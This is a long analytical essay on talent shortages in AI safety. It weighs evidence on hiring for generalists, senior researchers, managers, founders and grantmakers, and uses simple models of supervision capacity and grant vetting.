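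According to the post, about 20 research programmes are expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 from roughly seven programmes for other kinds of work. These figures are rough. The post's notes explain that the research total is extrapolated from data that ended in late 2024, and that the 300 includes fellows in journalism, start-up founders, and people preparing for policy work in the United States and the European Union through the Horizon and Talos programmes. None of the seven programmes mainly trains people to run operations or programmes at a safety nonprofit. The closest is Pathfinder, for organisers of university groups, and most of its fellows intend to become researchers. Kairos and Constellation estimate that Pathfinder and a few places at another fellowship, Astra, lead to between five and ten field-building hires a year.

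The post also estimates that a few thousand people work in AI safety as researchers and a few hundred in other roles, a ratio of about ten to one. The programmes have about seven or eight research fellows for each fellow of another kind, so they train generalists in at least the proportion in which the field already employs them. These figures suggest a shortage only if the field needs more generalists per researcher than it has now. Kairos and Constellation believe it does, because they see more good ideas ready to use than people able to carry them out.

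Their hiring evidence is more direct. They report that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, a good knowledge of AI safety, and general competence. This closely matches the definition of a mismatch, since the field has unfilled management posts and a surplus of researchers.

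The evidence is still informal. It comes from the writers' own hiring, unnamed organisations in their networks and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. Their examples of non-research hiring are mainly jobs that need more knowledge of AI safety than an introductory course gives, so the low counts do not describe every job outside research. The post makes an exception for specialists such as those in finance and law, whom employers can usually hire from outside the field. Kairos and Constellation also had a residency to fill. Żurek describes the same difficulty a month later, but she relies partly on posts like this one and so provides little independent confirmation.

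*New talent is coming to AI safety*, published later in 2026, gives a more mixed picture. It is based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who run organisations or match candidates with jobs. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post in special projects. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 candidates a round who looked ready to advance, several times the number that Kairos and Constellation report. But interviewees also said that posts stayed open for months.

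The two accounts may describe different stages of hiring, since twenty people can look qualified on paper when only three are. At another organisation, candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while one with a less obviously relevant background excelled. The accounts may also differ because managers set different requirements. A manager who asks only for competence will find more suitable people than one who also asks for years in the community.

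### Policy and security

Employers in governance want some skills that technical training does not provide. Interviewees told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates do not know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how policy gets made. They thought people learn much of this only by working in government, and recommended placements in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks over stand-alone policy projects. They also valued the ability to explain technical matters to non-experts and to work with opponents.

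Żurek compiled a similar list from five posts. It includes an understanding of institutions, a sense of political timing, and expertise in a subject such as AI hardware or the Chinese AI industry. Some of the wording matches MATS's, so the two lists probably share a source. She adds that newer, unpublished data suggest a need for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators.

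That is weak evidence for a claim about all of AI governance. MATS held fewer governance interviews than technical ones and warned readers about it. Żurek says she is less certain about governance than about anything else in her review. A mismatch is still plausible, because a graduate can learn to run machine-learning experiments in months, while government experience takes years to gain and few fellowships offer it. But public evidence does not show how many policy posts stay empty for that reason.

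The evidence on security skills comes mostly from job advertisements. *Information security* staff protect computer systems, including AI companies' stored models, from theft and attack. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of three years of AI safety posts on the 80,000 Hours job board, found that information security skills were very important at AI companies. According to a figure Żurek cites, nearly half of the companies' posts on the board involved them. She also notes that very few programmes train people in AI security.

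Job advertisements measure the demand for skills, but not the supply of people who have them. Even if half of a company's vacancies required security skills, they could all fill within weeks, because the company can recruit from banks, governments and the rest of the security industry. Showing a mismatch would require figures on how long the posts stay open or how many suitable people apply. The demand may also change. Żurek does not know what the work will look like given the abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, and would like somebody to forecast it.

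The same analysis of job posts found that employers often want a combination of skills. Leadership posts most often paired management with operations, strategy or policy, and research skills mattered little for them. Research posts often required a second skill, such as software engineering, management or policy.

### Missing skills or narrow requirements

Few applicants may meet all of a job's requirements even when no single requirement is unusual. Suppose 500 people apply for a programme manager's post, and a fifth of them meet the first of the three core requirements that Kairos and Constellation list, a fifth meet the second, and a fifth meet the third. If the three are unrelated, only four people will meet all of them (a fifth of a fifth of a fifth of 500), which is within the range of zero to five that the two organisations report. If the employer dropped one requirement, 20 people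 would be suitable.

Applicants who meet one of the requirements are probably less likely to meet the others. Żurek writes that candidates for senior operations posts are mostly either young people who are committed to the mission or experienced people who are not. Someone with 15 years of management experience has usually gained it outside AI safety. An employer who wants both that experience and long familiarity with AI safety may therefore find nobody, however many people apply.

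Employers have reasons for asking for both. One of the people who wrote the April post, speaking personally in the comments, said that a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic judgements almost every week, and that people without a good understanding of AI safety tend to get them wrong. Newcomers often start with mistaken ideas about the field's priorities. Learning enough can take them months and often fails, which makes such hires expensive and risky. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post, who runs educational programmes, had also struggled with people from outside the field and found many of the best staff by watching which volunteers got things done.

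Field-building seems to be the hardest case. Field-builders run fellowships, advise donors and match candidates with employers, so they need to know which organisations do good work and what kinds of people the field will need. Żurek thinks nobody can bring this knowledge from another field or get it from a reading group. She also claimed there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, apart from organisers in effective altruism.

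Several commenters disputed that. One pointed to the labour, civil rights, religious and health movements, and to the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation about 130 years old with chapters in every state and around four million members. The commenter estimated that such movements employ tens of thousands of people in field-building and organising jobs, many of them easy to find on LinkedIn. The commenter suggested that employers who cannot find them may be looking in the wrong places, or may be content with the people they already know.

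Żurek had already accepted, in reply to an earlier comment, that such people exist, but said employers cannot easily reach them because they have no common professional community and their job titles rarely include "field-building". That is weaker than the original claim, because it describes a difficulty in searching, which a good recruiter could reduce. It also leaves open how much of the skill carries over. Somebody who has recruited thousands of volunteers for a campaign knows how to organise people, but may never have had to judge which of 40 junior researchers deserves a place.

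How long an outsider takes to learn the field matters more, and estimates differ widely. In the comments on the April post, someone who does similar work at a think tank covering dozens of subjects said that a really good manager needs two or three weeks to learn the particulars of a new field. Several employers interviewed earlier by the team behind *New talent is coming to AI safety* estimated weeks for most generalist posts. They described a senior professional who joined with no AI safety experience, learned enough within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's work. A commenter who used to run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that this was typical without extensive individual mentoring. Żurek herself learned the field on a six-month field-building fellowship with a mentor.

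None of these estimates is in years, so it is hard to justify requiring long familiarity with the field for most generalist jobs. The requirement may be stricter in practice than employers intend. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five people on the hiring side described screening questions that depended on attending events, taking part in certain programmes and knowing the community's vocabulary. Those questions measure how long someone has been in the community, which is a poor guide to how well they understand the problem. Candidates also found posts that combined several jobs and, in one case, a work test for a skill that was not central to the role. A public health worker in the comments had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety work. If employers screen in this way, some of the people they consider unsuitable could have done the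 job.

For the 80,000 Hours newsletter *Survey results* (2025), Benjamin Todd and a colleague surveyed 38 people who run leading organisations in the field, and concluded that skills combined with knowledge of AI safety may be especially valuable. They added that candidates often need only initiative and a willingness to learn, not ten years of experience or a niche skill. The newsletter was written to encourage job hunters, so it probably makes the entry conditions sound easier than they are. Even so, it is some evidence against the idea that every post needs a rare kind of person.

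When a job needs a combination of skills, the skill that takes longest to acquire is a better guide to where to recruit than the total number of requirements. A former congressional staffer can learn about AI safety in months, whereas a fellow who knows AI safety well needs years to learn how Congress works. The same is true of senior operations and security jobs. Because experience is the scarce part in all these jobs, it makes sense to recruit experienced people from outside the field and teach them about AI safety. An employer who has left a post empty for nine months rather than spend four months teaching an experienced outsider has probably set the requirements too narrowly.

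The strongest objection to that advice, made in the April post, is that the teaching often fails. If half of outside hires never come to understand the field, a small organisation that can afford only one programme manager may reasonably keep waiting. Nobody in the debate has published how often the teaching fails, or compared outsiders with insiders a year into the same job. Larger organisations run less risk because they can give a newcomer a narrower job with fewer strategic decisions. They are also more likely to have someone free to teach.

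## Too few senior people

Many AI safety employers have nobody free to teach a newcomer. The *senior shortage* claim is that the field cannot make good use of its junior people until it has more senior ones.

The most useful definition of seniority is the ability to choose a research question worth months of work, lead a team, and judge the quality of other people's work, all without supervision. Age and job titles are poor guides to this. BlueDot Impact profiled the people its hiring managers wanted. In these profiles, a research lead can take a study from the first question to publication and open up directions that others follow. A senior engineer can turn vague requirements into a working system and help a junior colleague fix a difficult bug. No profile specified a number of years of experience, and a few impressive projects could count instead.

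These abilities don't always come together. According to *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (80,000 Hours, 2026), based on a conversation with MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd, research managers, who look after other people's projects, often don't need to be great researchers, and former project managers or executive coaches can do the job well. Conversely, several employers told MATS in 2024 that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise.

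A course can sometimes fix an ordinary skills mismatch. Research judgement in AI safety, however, mostly comes from years of seeing which projects succeed and arguing about why. A 30-hour course can explain the field's problems, but it can't teach someone how to tell which of five experiments is worth running. By contrast, people learn management in every industry.

Fast growth alone makes experience scarce. If a field grows by 50 per cent a year, then five years ago it was about 13 per cent of its present size, so at most 13 per cent of its people can have five years' experience in it. At 10 per cent growth, the maximum is 62 per cent. BlueDot found that employers accept this scarcity and look for a strong record on similar projects outside the field.

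### How scarce supervisors keep juniors out

The most detailed account of how the shortage works comes from interviews that MATS Research held in late 2025 with team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers. MATS chose their organisations based on its own knowledge of the field, and included AI companies, safety nonprofits and businesses, think tanks, government bodies and funders.

A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality falls. An organisation with money for more staff therefore cannot simply hire more juniors, and looks for people who can set their own agenda and contribute straight away. Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, it wants strong evidence about each candidate, and it most trusts its own experience of working with them or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement it knows. Promising juniors who have neither are not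 hired and miss the experience that would have made them senior, which is part of why the shortage continues.

A laboratory might have four senior researchers who can each supervise five people. If they already supervise 18, they have two places left, even if the laboratory has money for ten more salaries. Say a junior takes up a whole place and a fairly independent researcher takes up a fifth of one. The laboratory can then hire two juniors or ten independent researchers, so it turns away very good juniors while it looks for independent researchers. If only three of those apply, it can hire them and one junior, and six salaries go unspent. The director will conclude that the field has too few people, while the rejected juniors conclude the opposite.

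MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Nobody measured how many juniors a senior researcher can supervise, or what happened to teams that went over the limit. The explanation also doesn't fit every employer, since some larger organisations had people free to supervise but could not hire because of internal headcount rules. MATS also has an interest in the result, because it describes fellowships as crucial to hiring.

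Other accounts agree, but some of them share sources. Kidd, whose views 80,000 Hours reported, also guided the MATS study. Żurek says research managers are particularly hard to find, but she relies heavily on MATS. BlueDot's interviews are separate evidence, and 80,000 Hours' remark that other leaders had told it similar things is partly separate.

Job advertisements offer a partial check on whether senior people are in short supply. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 vacancies in the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title, such as director, principal or chief of staff, and only 6 per cent, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. Eleven advertisements stated a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years.

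A count on a single day gives extra weight to jobs that take a long time to fill. If a director's post stays open for nine months and a junior post for one, an employer that creates equal numbers of each will usually have nine senior vacancies for every junior one. Employers could therefore be hiring plenty of juniors quickly and still produce this snapshot. It would still suggest that senior posts are harder to fill, although the compiler warns that much senior hiring never appears on public lists.

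### What one manager is worth

MATS began its 2024 study partly to check the common claim that research leadership was the main limit on AI safety. It found the claim somewhat accurate, mostly for mid-sized organisations looking for managers, though even there people skills were often more important than deep research insight.

In the discussion that followed, MATS also estimated that a manager who makes room for five to ten more researchers is worth roughly 2.5 to 5 employees, assuming the manager deserves credit for about half of what the team produces.

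The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, is a standard way to justify the half, although MATS did not spell it out. It gives each person the average of what they add over every order in which the team could have formed. Suppose ten researchers can do nothing without a manager and the manager produces nothing alone. A manager who arrives first adds nothing, and one who arrives last adds the output of all ten. Across all orders, the manager adds an average of five researchers' output, which is half the total. Each researcher gets half of their own output, because the manager is equally likely to arrive before or after them.

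MATS attached two conditions, that the employer could not have hired those researchers without the manager and that it can hire them afterwards. If a new manager makes room for five people but the employer finds only two, the manager is worth one employee. The same is true if existing supervisors could have taken on three of the five. An employer with unused supervision capacity but no money for salaries gains almost nothing from another manager.

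A funder deciding whether to pay for the manager also has to count the cost of the five to ten extra salaries and any useful work the researchers might have done elsewhere. Crediting the manager with half the team's output is fair, but it doesn't measure what the funder gets for its money.

A shortage of a few senior people can prevent many research posts from being created. MATS estimated that each new safety team needs one or two managers and five to ten researchers who run experiments. If the field lacked 20 managers, 100 to 200 research posts might not exist. Job boards would show only the 20 management vacancies, because employers do not advertise jobs that nobody can supervise. Filling those 20 posts would make a large difference, but if 200 managers were trained, most would have no team to manage.

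Employers can also ease part of the shortage. Many promote researchers who have been with them for more than a year into management, so they need fewer managers from outside. MATS expected Anthropic to lower its requirements for managers if a lack of them became a serious limit, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people management from research leadership. But according to 80,000 Hours, people drawn to AI safety generally want to do research themselves rather than manage other people's.

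### The effect of AI tools

Interviewees in the MATS Research study suggested that AI tools were making the shortage worse. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and they were moving towards using agents, AI systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves, to write whole features of a program. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors did, because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and somebody had to rewrite it later. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems.

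In the hypothetical laboratory, an agent runs the routine experiments that used to justify supervising a junior researcher. Checking the agent's output still takes up the same senior researchers' time. New hires therefore need to be able to judge whether an agent ran an experiment properly, which is a higher standard than being able to run one themselves.

This could make senior people even scarcer in the long run. Juniors learn judgement partly by doing routine work and finding out what was wrong with it. If employers stop paying for that work, fewer people will be ready to lead in the 2030s. The tools might also help, if agents answer juniors' simpler questions and let them complete more projects a year. The study gives managers' impressions and forecasts, and does not compare how quickly juniors learn with and without AI.

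### Experienced people who cannot get in

Some experienced professionals from other fields have struggled to enter AI safety despite the reported shortage of senior people. 80,000 Hours tells readers that someone who has managed and grown a team of 30 or more could make a big difference at a leading safety organisation, even without much direct experience of AI. The 18 professionals interviewed in 2026 about their attempts to enter the field had worked for 15 years on average, and 13 called the move the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven reached a point where they could no longer keep putting in the effort.

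The sample cannot be used to estimate how often such people find work, because most of them came forward after an earlier article on the same problem, and the interviewers did not separate those who had found work from those still looking. But the interviews raise the question of whether the field lacks senior people or fails to hire the ones who apply.

A real lack of qualified people is the most likely explanation for the shortage of research leaders. Fifteen years in law or consulting do not teach anyone which safety experiments matter, so a laboratory can reject a very capable lawyer and still be short of senior researchers. A real lack is a much weaker explanation for the shortage in operations, because other industries employ many people who have done such jobs. Żurek reports that heads of operations and chiefs of staff are especially scarce, and that one good head of operations can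 allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. In its 2025 survey, 80,000 Hours also found that great chiefs of staff were hard to hire.

Employers may not recognise experienced people from outside the field. In the 2026 interviews, three organisations struggled to interpret qualifications from elsewhere. In eight accounts, experienced candidates faced interviewers who were still learning to assess that kind of work, some of them early in their own careers. One candidate with about 15 years in senior digital product jobs found that organisations could not think of a way to use those skills.

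Employers may also recognise the experience but not trust it. A fellow who has spent three months with a well-known mentor has a reference that a laboratory director can interpret, while a hospital administrator with 20 years' experience probably does not. A mistake in a senior post also does more harm, because a bad head of operations affects everyone in the organisation. The cautious hiring that keeps juniors out can therefore keep out the outsiders who would relieve the shortage. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high impact roles*, a forum post, gives a lack of "context" as the least obvious reason why employers reject people with the right skills early on. For most jobs outside research, the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could supply enough context. They also considered one to three years of general policy experience plenty for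 policy work, so a candidate with 15 years may have far more than the job needs.

Other experienced people may be unwilling to accept the terms. The blog essay *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* draws on interviews with senior people in AI assurance, the work of checking that AI systems are safe and reliable. It lists what such people reasonably want, which is at least two years of secure funding, a job that looks like a step up, and fair pay. Project grants often last a year, which may suit a recent graduate but not someone with a mortgage and children.

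The essayist puts the largest reasonable salary cut at around 50 per cent. Market data suggest that moving from the 90th to the 25th percentile of pay means a cut of about 40 per cent, and that moving from a large organisation to a small one means two further cuts of about 10 per cent each. Someone who makes both moves keeps about 49 per cent of the old salary. But exceptional people in business often earn more in bonuses and shares than in salary, and nonprofits rarely offer either. A manager who gives up a $300,000 salary and $300,000 in shares for a $150,000 salary takes a 75 per cent pay cut.

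The essayist adds that funders already meet these needs for their own staff. Coefficient Giving paid senior programme officers $250,000 to $400,000. That weakens the claim that nonprofits cannot pay senior people properly, although small organisations have much less money. BlueDot found that the hiring managers it consulted, whose organisations had fewer than 50 staff, could not match the pay of large technology companies and looked for people motivated by something other than pay.

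Pay does not explain all of the difficulty. At least three of the 2026 interviewees had left stable, well-paid jobs to move into AI safety while supporting families. But interviews with people trying to enter the field miss those who never applied because of the salary. Location puts off others. In the comments on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Emily Marais asked for opportunities that don't require relocating for months at a time.

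The case for a shortage of senior people is therefore strongest for those who can choose research directions. For managers and operations staff, the evidence points more towards problems with recognition, trust and terms, which employers and funders can address faster than anyone can train a research leader.

### Leaders and founders

The evidence is weakest for leaders. Żurek suspects that AI safety has too few of them, and had heard of a few organisations that struggled for a long time to hire one, but she found no systematic data either way. A shortage could be hard to see from outside, because when a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of duty, and the post then looks filled.

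She suggests that leaders might be scarce because the rewards are low. A company's chief executive usually has more status and money than anyone else there, whereas leading an AI safety organisation often brings no more reward than technical research, and more risk and responsibility. Few people who could do research have much reason to lead instead, and the fellowships that bring people into the field mainly select researchers.

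Job postings give some evidence of what employers want from leaders. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers 349 leadership vacancies at 142 organisations. The 80,000 Hours job board listed management as a main skill for 52 per cent of them and research for only 8.6 per cent. The board lists only the most important skills for each role, so some roles not listed under research may still need technical knowledge. Even so, the figures give reason to doubt that promoting good researchers is the best way to find leaders.

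Żurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. She guesses that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, and that perhaps only a few of those that survive achieve much. She knew of no incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) that had published anything about a lack of promising founders. There might be enough of them but too little support. MATS reports that 10 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations, so at least one research programme produces a fair number of founders.

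The opposing case rests mostly on argument. *AI safety undervalues founders* claims that the field gives founders and field-builders less status than researchers and prolific writers, which drives able people away and slows the field's growth. Its writer, who founded an AI safety organisation, declared a conflict of interest and admitted having less evidence than the claims deserved. 80,000 Hours also says the field lacks founders, and that plenty of money is available, especially for businesses in AI security and interpretability.

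A LessWrong critic of *AI safety undervalues founders* agreed that many more people should found organisations but thought its arguments were weak. The critic gave the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind as the obvious examples of AI safety founders. The best organisations seemed to the critic to come from people who also wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problems, though the critic doubted that even this predicted much.

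A new organisation also needs senior people. If a researcher who supervises six juniors leaves to found a lab, her old employer immediately loses six supervision places. The new lab may eventually support more people, but only after she has raised the money, hired a team and found another supervisor.

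## Too little capacity to vet and train newcomers

A researcher who leaves a lab to found her own cannot hire anyone until a funder agrees to back her. Someone at the funder has to read her proposal, talk to people who have worked with her, and persuade a senior colleague to approve the grant. If that person already has a hundred proposals to read, the new lab may start a year late or not at all, even though both the money and the founder are available.

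*Vetting* means finding out which people and projects are good, and *training* means making people good at the work. Fellowships do both, because mentors teach their fellows and also see how well they work, but a shortage of vetting limits a field differently from a shortage of training. Suppose 100 people want to join a field that has enough money to employ them all. Twenty could do the work today, and another 40 could do it after six months with a good teacher. If employers have time to assess only 25 people, picked at random, they will find about five of the 20 who are ready, and the other 15 will conclude that nobody wanted them. If employers instead know exactly how good everyone is but have teachers for only ten people, they can hire all 20 who are ready, but 30 of the 40 learners will never become useful to the field. Better references would help employers find the 15 they missed,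 but the 30 would still need teachers.

### The 2019 argument

*EA is vetting-constrained* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2019, when people there were describing how hard it was to get a job in the movement. The writer called the argument a personal impression and stayed anonymous to avoid endangering projects that needed money from the funders under discussion. Its three premises are that the movement had billions of dollars, that many talented people wanted to work in it but could not find jobs, and that at least 10 to 20 young organisations wanted to use the money to hire them. If all three are true, something must be keeping the money from reaching those organisations.

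The third premise is the weakest. The writer estimated the number and knew at least five of the founders personally, but that shows only that the organisations wanted money, not that they would have used it well.

The writer thought the failure lay in delegation. Anyone who delegates work needs a way to tell who can do it. Companies use hiring standards and performance reviews, universities use prestige and rough measures of quality, and markets use sales. Effective altruism relied on a few established organisations that hired people directly and a few grantmakers who assessed projects.

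There were two possible explanations for why more new organisations were not funded. Grantmakers might have had high standards and judged the new organisations too weak, perhaps to protect the movement's reputation. Or there might have been too few grantmakers to check new organisations in time, so they held back or funded established ones. The writer thought both were probably true and gave two anecdotes for the second. One funder turned down a start-up after an interview, admitting that it lacked the expertise to evaluate the project and relied on references instead. Another start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and still had not answered.

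The writer also argued that high standards could not explain everything. Most of the money from EA Funds, which pools donations from members of the movement, seemed to go to established organisations, and the writer doubted that every one of them did better work per extra dollar than every new one. A commenter answered that the figures dated from August 2018 and that the two payouts between then and the post had included less established projects.

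Several grantmakers replied. Denise Melchin managed the EA Meta Fund, which funded projects to build the movement itself. She had just run its first open application round, had received far fewer applications than she expected, and had time left over for vetting. The fund supported about a quarter of the applicants. About half were clearly below the bar, and when she investigated the borderline quarter, her first impression usually held. She concluded that her area lacked mentoring and active outreach to possible founders. She said the same a year later, when the fund was receiving only about 12 applications per round.

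Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought the post was roughly right but described the problem differently. She said funders had already made many of the easy grants, and each further one took more effort. The case might be confusing, the team might need advice, the project might need a new focus, or the grantmaker might have to find someone to do it. She wanted more experienced grantmakers and mentors.

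Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with expertise and good judgement. A grantmaker assessing a start-up that works partly on AI alignment often has to ask an expert, and junior experts hesitate to endorse anything very ambitious. Hiring more staff at the funders would therefore help less than people expected. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in what they fund and rely heavily on judging the team.

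### How the bar affects the shortage

One reader of the 2019 post pointed out that the apparent shortage of vetting depends on how high funders set the bar. A funder with impossibly high standards would reject everything however many assessors it had, while a funder with no standards would not need any. If there is too little vetting, either the standards are right and funders need more assessors, or the standards are too high, which the reader thought more likely. Zabel suspected that a lower bar would be bad for the world, though she could not easily explain why.

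The value of vetting depends on the funder's bar, which is the amount of good that a dollar would do in its best alternative use. In a simple model, a funder has 100 proposals that would cost $100,000 each. Thirty would each produce $400,000 of good and 70 would produce nothing. The table gives the good that the grants do minus the good that the same money would have done elsewhere.

| Bar, per dollar | Best result without vetting | Result with perfect vetting | Gain from vetting |
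|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12 million (fund all) | $12 million | $0 |
| $1 | $2 million (fund all) | $9 million | $7 million |
| $2 | $0 (fund none) | $6 million | $6 million |
| $3 | $0 (fund none) | $3 million | $3 million |
| $5 | $0 (fund none) | $0 (fund none) | $0 |

Vetting is worthless when the funding bar is at either extreme. But lowering the bar from $3 to $1 makes vetting more valuable, because more is at stake in telling good projects from bad ones. So a funder whose bar is too high may need to lower it and hire more assessors.

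The model also assumes that a bad project only wastes money. If some AI safety projects could do harm, for example by provoking a political backlash, vetting would be useful even to a funder with unlimited money.

### Grantmakers in 2026

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) gives the usual estimate of the number of AI safety grantmakers: 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide who investigate and recommend grants, or 70 to 90 if programme leaders and advisers count. Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years, spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If the lower range is right, Manifund's total of about $566 million for 2025 works out at $9 million to $19 million per grantmaker.

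Hazell often saw proposals that might well have met the bar be rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He also thought the money was growing much faster than the staff. The number of programme staff working on global catastrophic risks at Coefficient Giving roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, and grew 2 to 2.5 times between 2022 and 2025. That is average growth of at most about 36 per cent a year, while Manifund expects Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding to grow about 2.4 times in 2026 alone.

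Some funders have recently hired faster. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in a year and Longview went from four grantmakers to ten. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*, Longview reported a staff of about 25, planned to have more than 35 by the end of the year, and expected to be the second-largest AI safety grantmaker in 2026.

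The strongest statement of the problem is *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), published in May by Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving. He expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually stay in an account for another year. His team had closed an open call for proposals to free staff for other work, and it routinely hired fewer people than planned. In August, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reported that other major funders say the same and estimated that the field will need dozens of new grantmakers.

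Most of these statements come from funders who were recruiting, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and the writer's former employer. But the statements are specific, and it is embarrassing for a funder to admit that it turns away good proposals for lack of time.

A delay can also do more harm than the loss of a year's interest on the money. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thought a slower funder would probably have lost them.

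#### Is the workload really too high?

Marcus Abramovitch tested the claim with rough arithmetic in the comments on Muehlhauser's post. He assumed 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker looks after about three organisations, and many of their grants are renewals that need little review. The 1,400 includes people at AI companies and in government, who don't need grants, so the real load would be lower.

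A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the number of people already in the field is the wrong comparison, because grantmakers spend much of their time on people who might join it. Rejected proposals also take time. 80,000 Hours says that a single call for proposals can bring in 500 projects. At five hours each, reviewing them would take 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. If the funder supports 50 of them, Abramovitch's ratio leaves out the other 450. His arithmetic shows that grantmakers could easily keep in touch with the organisations they already fund, but not how many new ones they have time to consider.

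The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, pointed out that the fund hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient Giving ought to be able to do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million.

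Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. It might want money from other funders for independence. Its further plans might fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. It might have found new uses for money since its last grant, and his team could not reinvestigate every grantee every few months. Or it might be waiting in the queue. Only the last two reasons reflect a shortage of vetting capacity. He added that most of his new staff time would go into working out what the field lacks, designing a project to provide it and recruiting a founder, which takes far more time per dollar granted than responding to applications.

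This type of work, *active grantmaking*, changes what is scarce. Coefficient Giving says in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that it receives no promising applications for most of the activities it would like to see. Melchin found something similar in 2019. Hiring more people to read applications would not fix this. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, accepted that there was plenty of money and few strong applicants, but said funders should hire only if active grantmaking works, and he had not seen strong enough evidence that it does. Hazell and 80,000 Hours give some examples of successes but no success rate.

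*What's wrong with grantmaking?*, a forum post, argues that active grantmaking makes the queue worse, because evaluations at Coefficient Giving already regularly take months. An applicant currently has to diagnose what the field needs, design a project and offer to run it, and the grantmaker has to judge all three at once. The post proposes that specialists design projects in advance, so that the grantmaker only has to decide whether a particular person can carry out a particular plan. That would shorten each evaluation, but someone would still have to judge whether the specialists had chosen well.

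#### How sure a funder needs to be

A funder can also save time by vetting less thoroughly, which is a separate question from how good a project has to be. Buhl, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, suspected that Coefficient Giving was short of grantmakers because it wanted its own detailed view of each grant, and asked why it did not relax that requirement instead of hiring.

Suppose the funder has the same 100 proposals and one assessor with 200 hours. If ten hours on a proposal always gives the right answer, the assessor can cover 20 proposals and find six good ones. The funder then spends $600,000 and does $2.4 million of good, or $4 per dollar. If two hours gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, the assessor can cover all 100. The funder then backs 24 of the 30 good projects and 14 of the 70 bad ones, spending $3.8 million to do $9.6 million of good, or about $2.50 per dollar.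 The thorough method does more good per dollar, but the quick one does more good overall as long as the funder's bar is below $2.25 per dollar.

Funders seem to have moved in this direction. Hazell replied to Buhl in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were requiring less rigorous investigations than a year earlier. Longview's *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, a job advertisement from the same month, allows for very brief investigations when warranted.

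Funders can also learn about a project after funding it. In 2021 *EA is vetting-constrained* proposed that funders be generous with first grants but keep them short, talk to the recipient after each period, and stop paying when they lose confidence. One of the writer's own projects was funded this way. The funder talked to the writer for about an hour a month and eventually withdrew, and the writer then knew to give up. A later application, which the writer thought had a 20 per cent chance, got only a "no". That carried about 0.3 bits of information, compared with one bit for a coin toss. Applicants who learn so little from a rejection are unlikely to write a better proposal next time, and the next assessor will have just as much work to do.

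#### Hiring the assessors

Funders that are short of assessors also have to review applications for assessor jobs. Coefficient Giving extended the deadline of its spring 2026 hiring round because it had too few applications. In June a commenter posted what he said was the rejection email, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications. At 15 minutes each, 1,500 applications would take one person 375 hours to review, or more than nine weeks of full-time work. For the reasons given earlier about counting applicants, the total doesn't prove that the shortage was imaginary, as some commenters claimed.

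The email listed what had made candidates stand out: prior involvement with the field, good ideas for projects, and clear reasoning about uncertainty. Jake Mendel's *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) describes an even narrower profile for technical roles. His team wanted people who knew the field well and could succeed as researchers, but most such people prefer to stay in research. When Coefficient Giving offered him his job, it told him he was the only candidate left. He wrote that the team would lower its hiring bar slightly, but that lowering it a lot would do diffuse long-term damage. He allowed that not lowering it further might be the wrong decision.

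Hazell gave a more concrete reason for caution. A manager can review a junior researcher's paper before anyone else sees it, but can't easily check a grantmaker's judgement about a person without repeating much of the investigation. But he also thought Coefficient Giving had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

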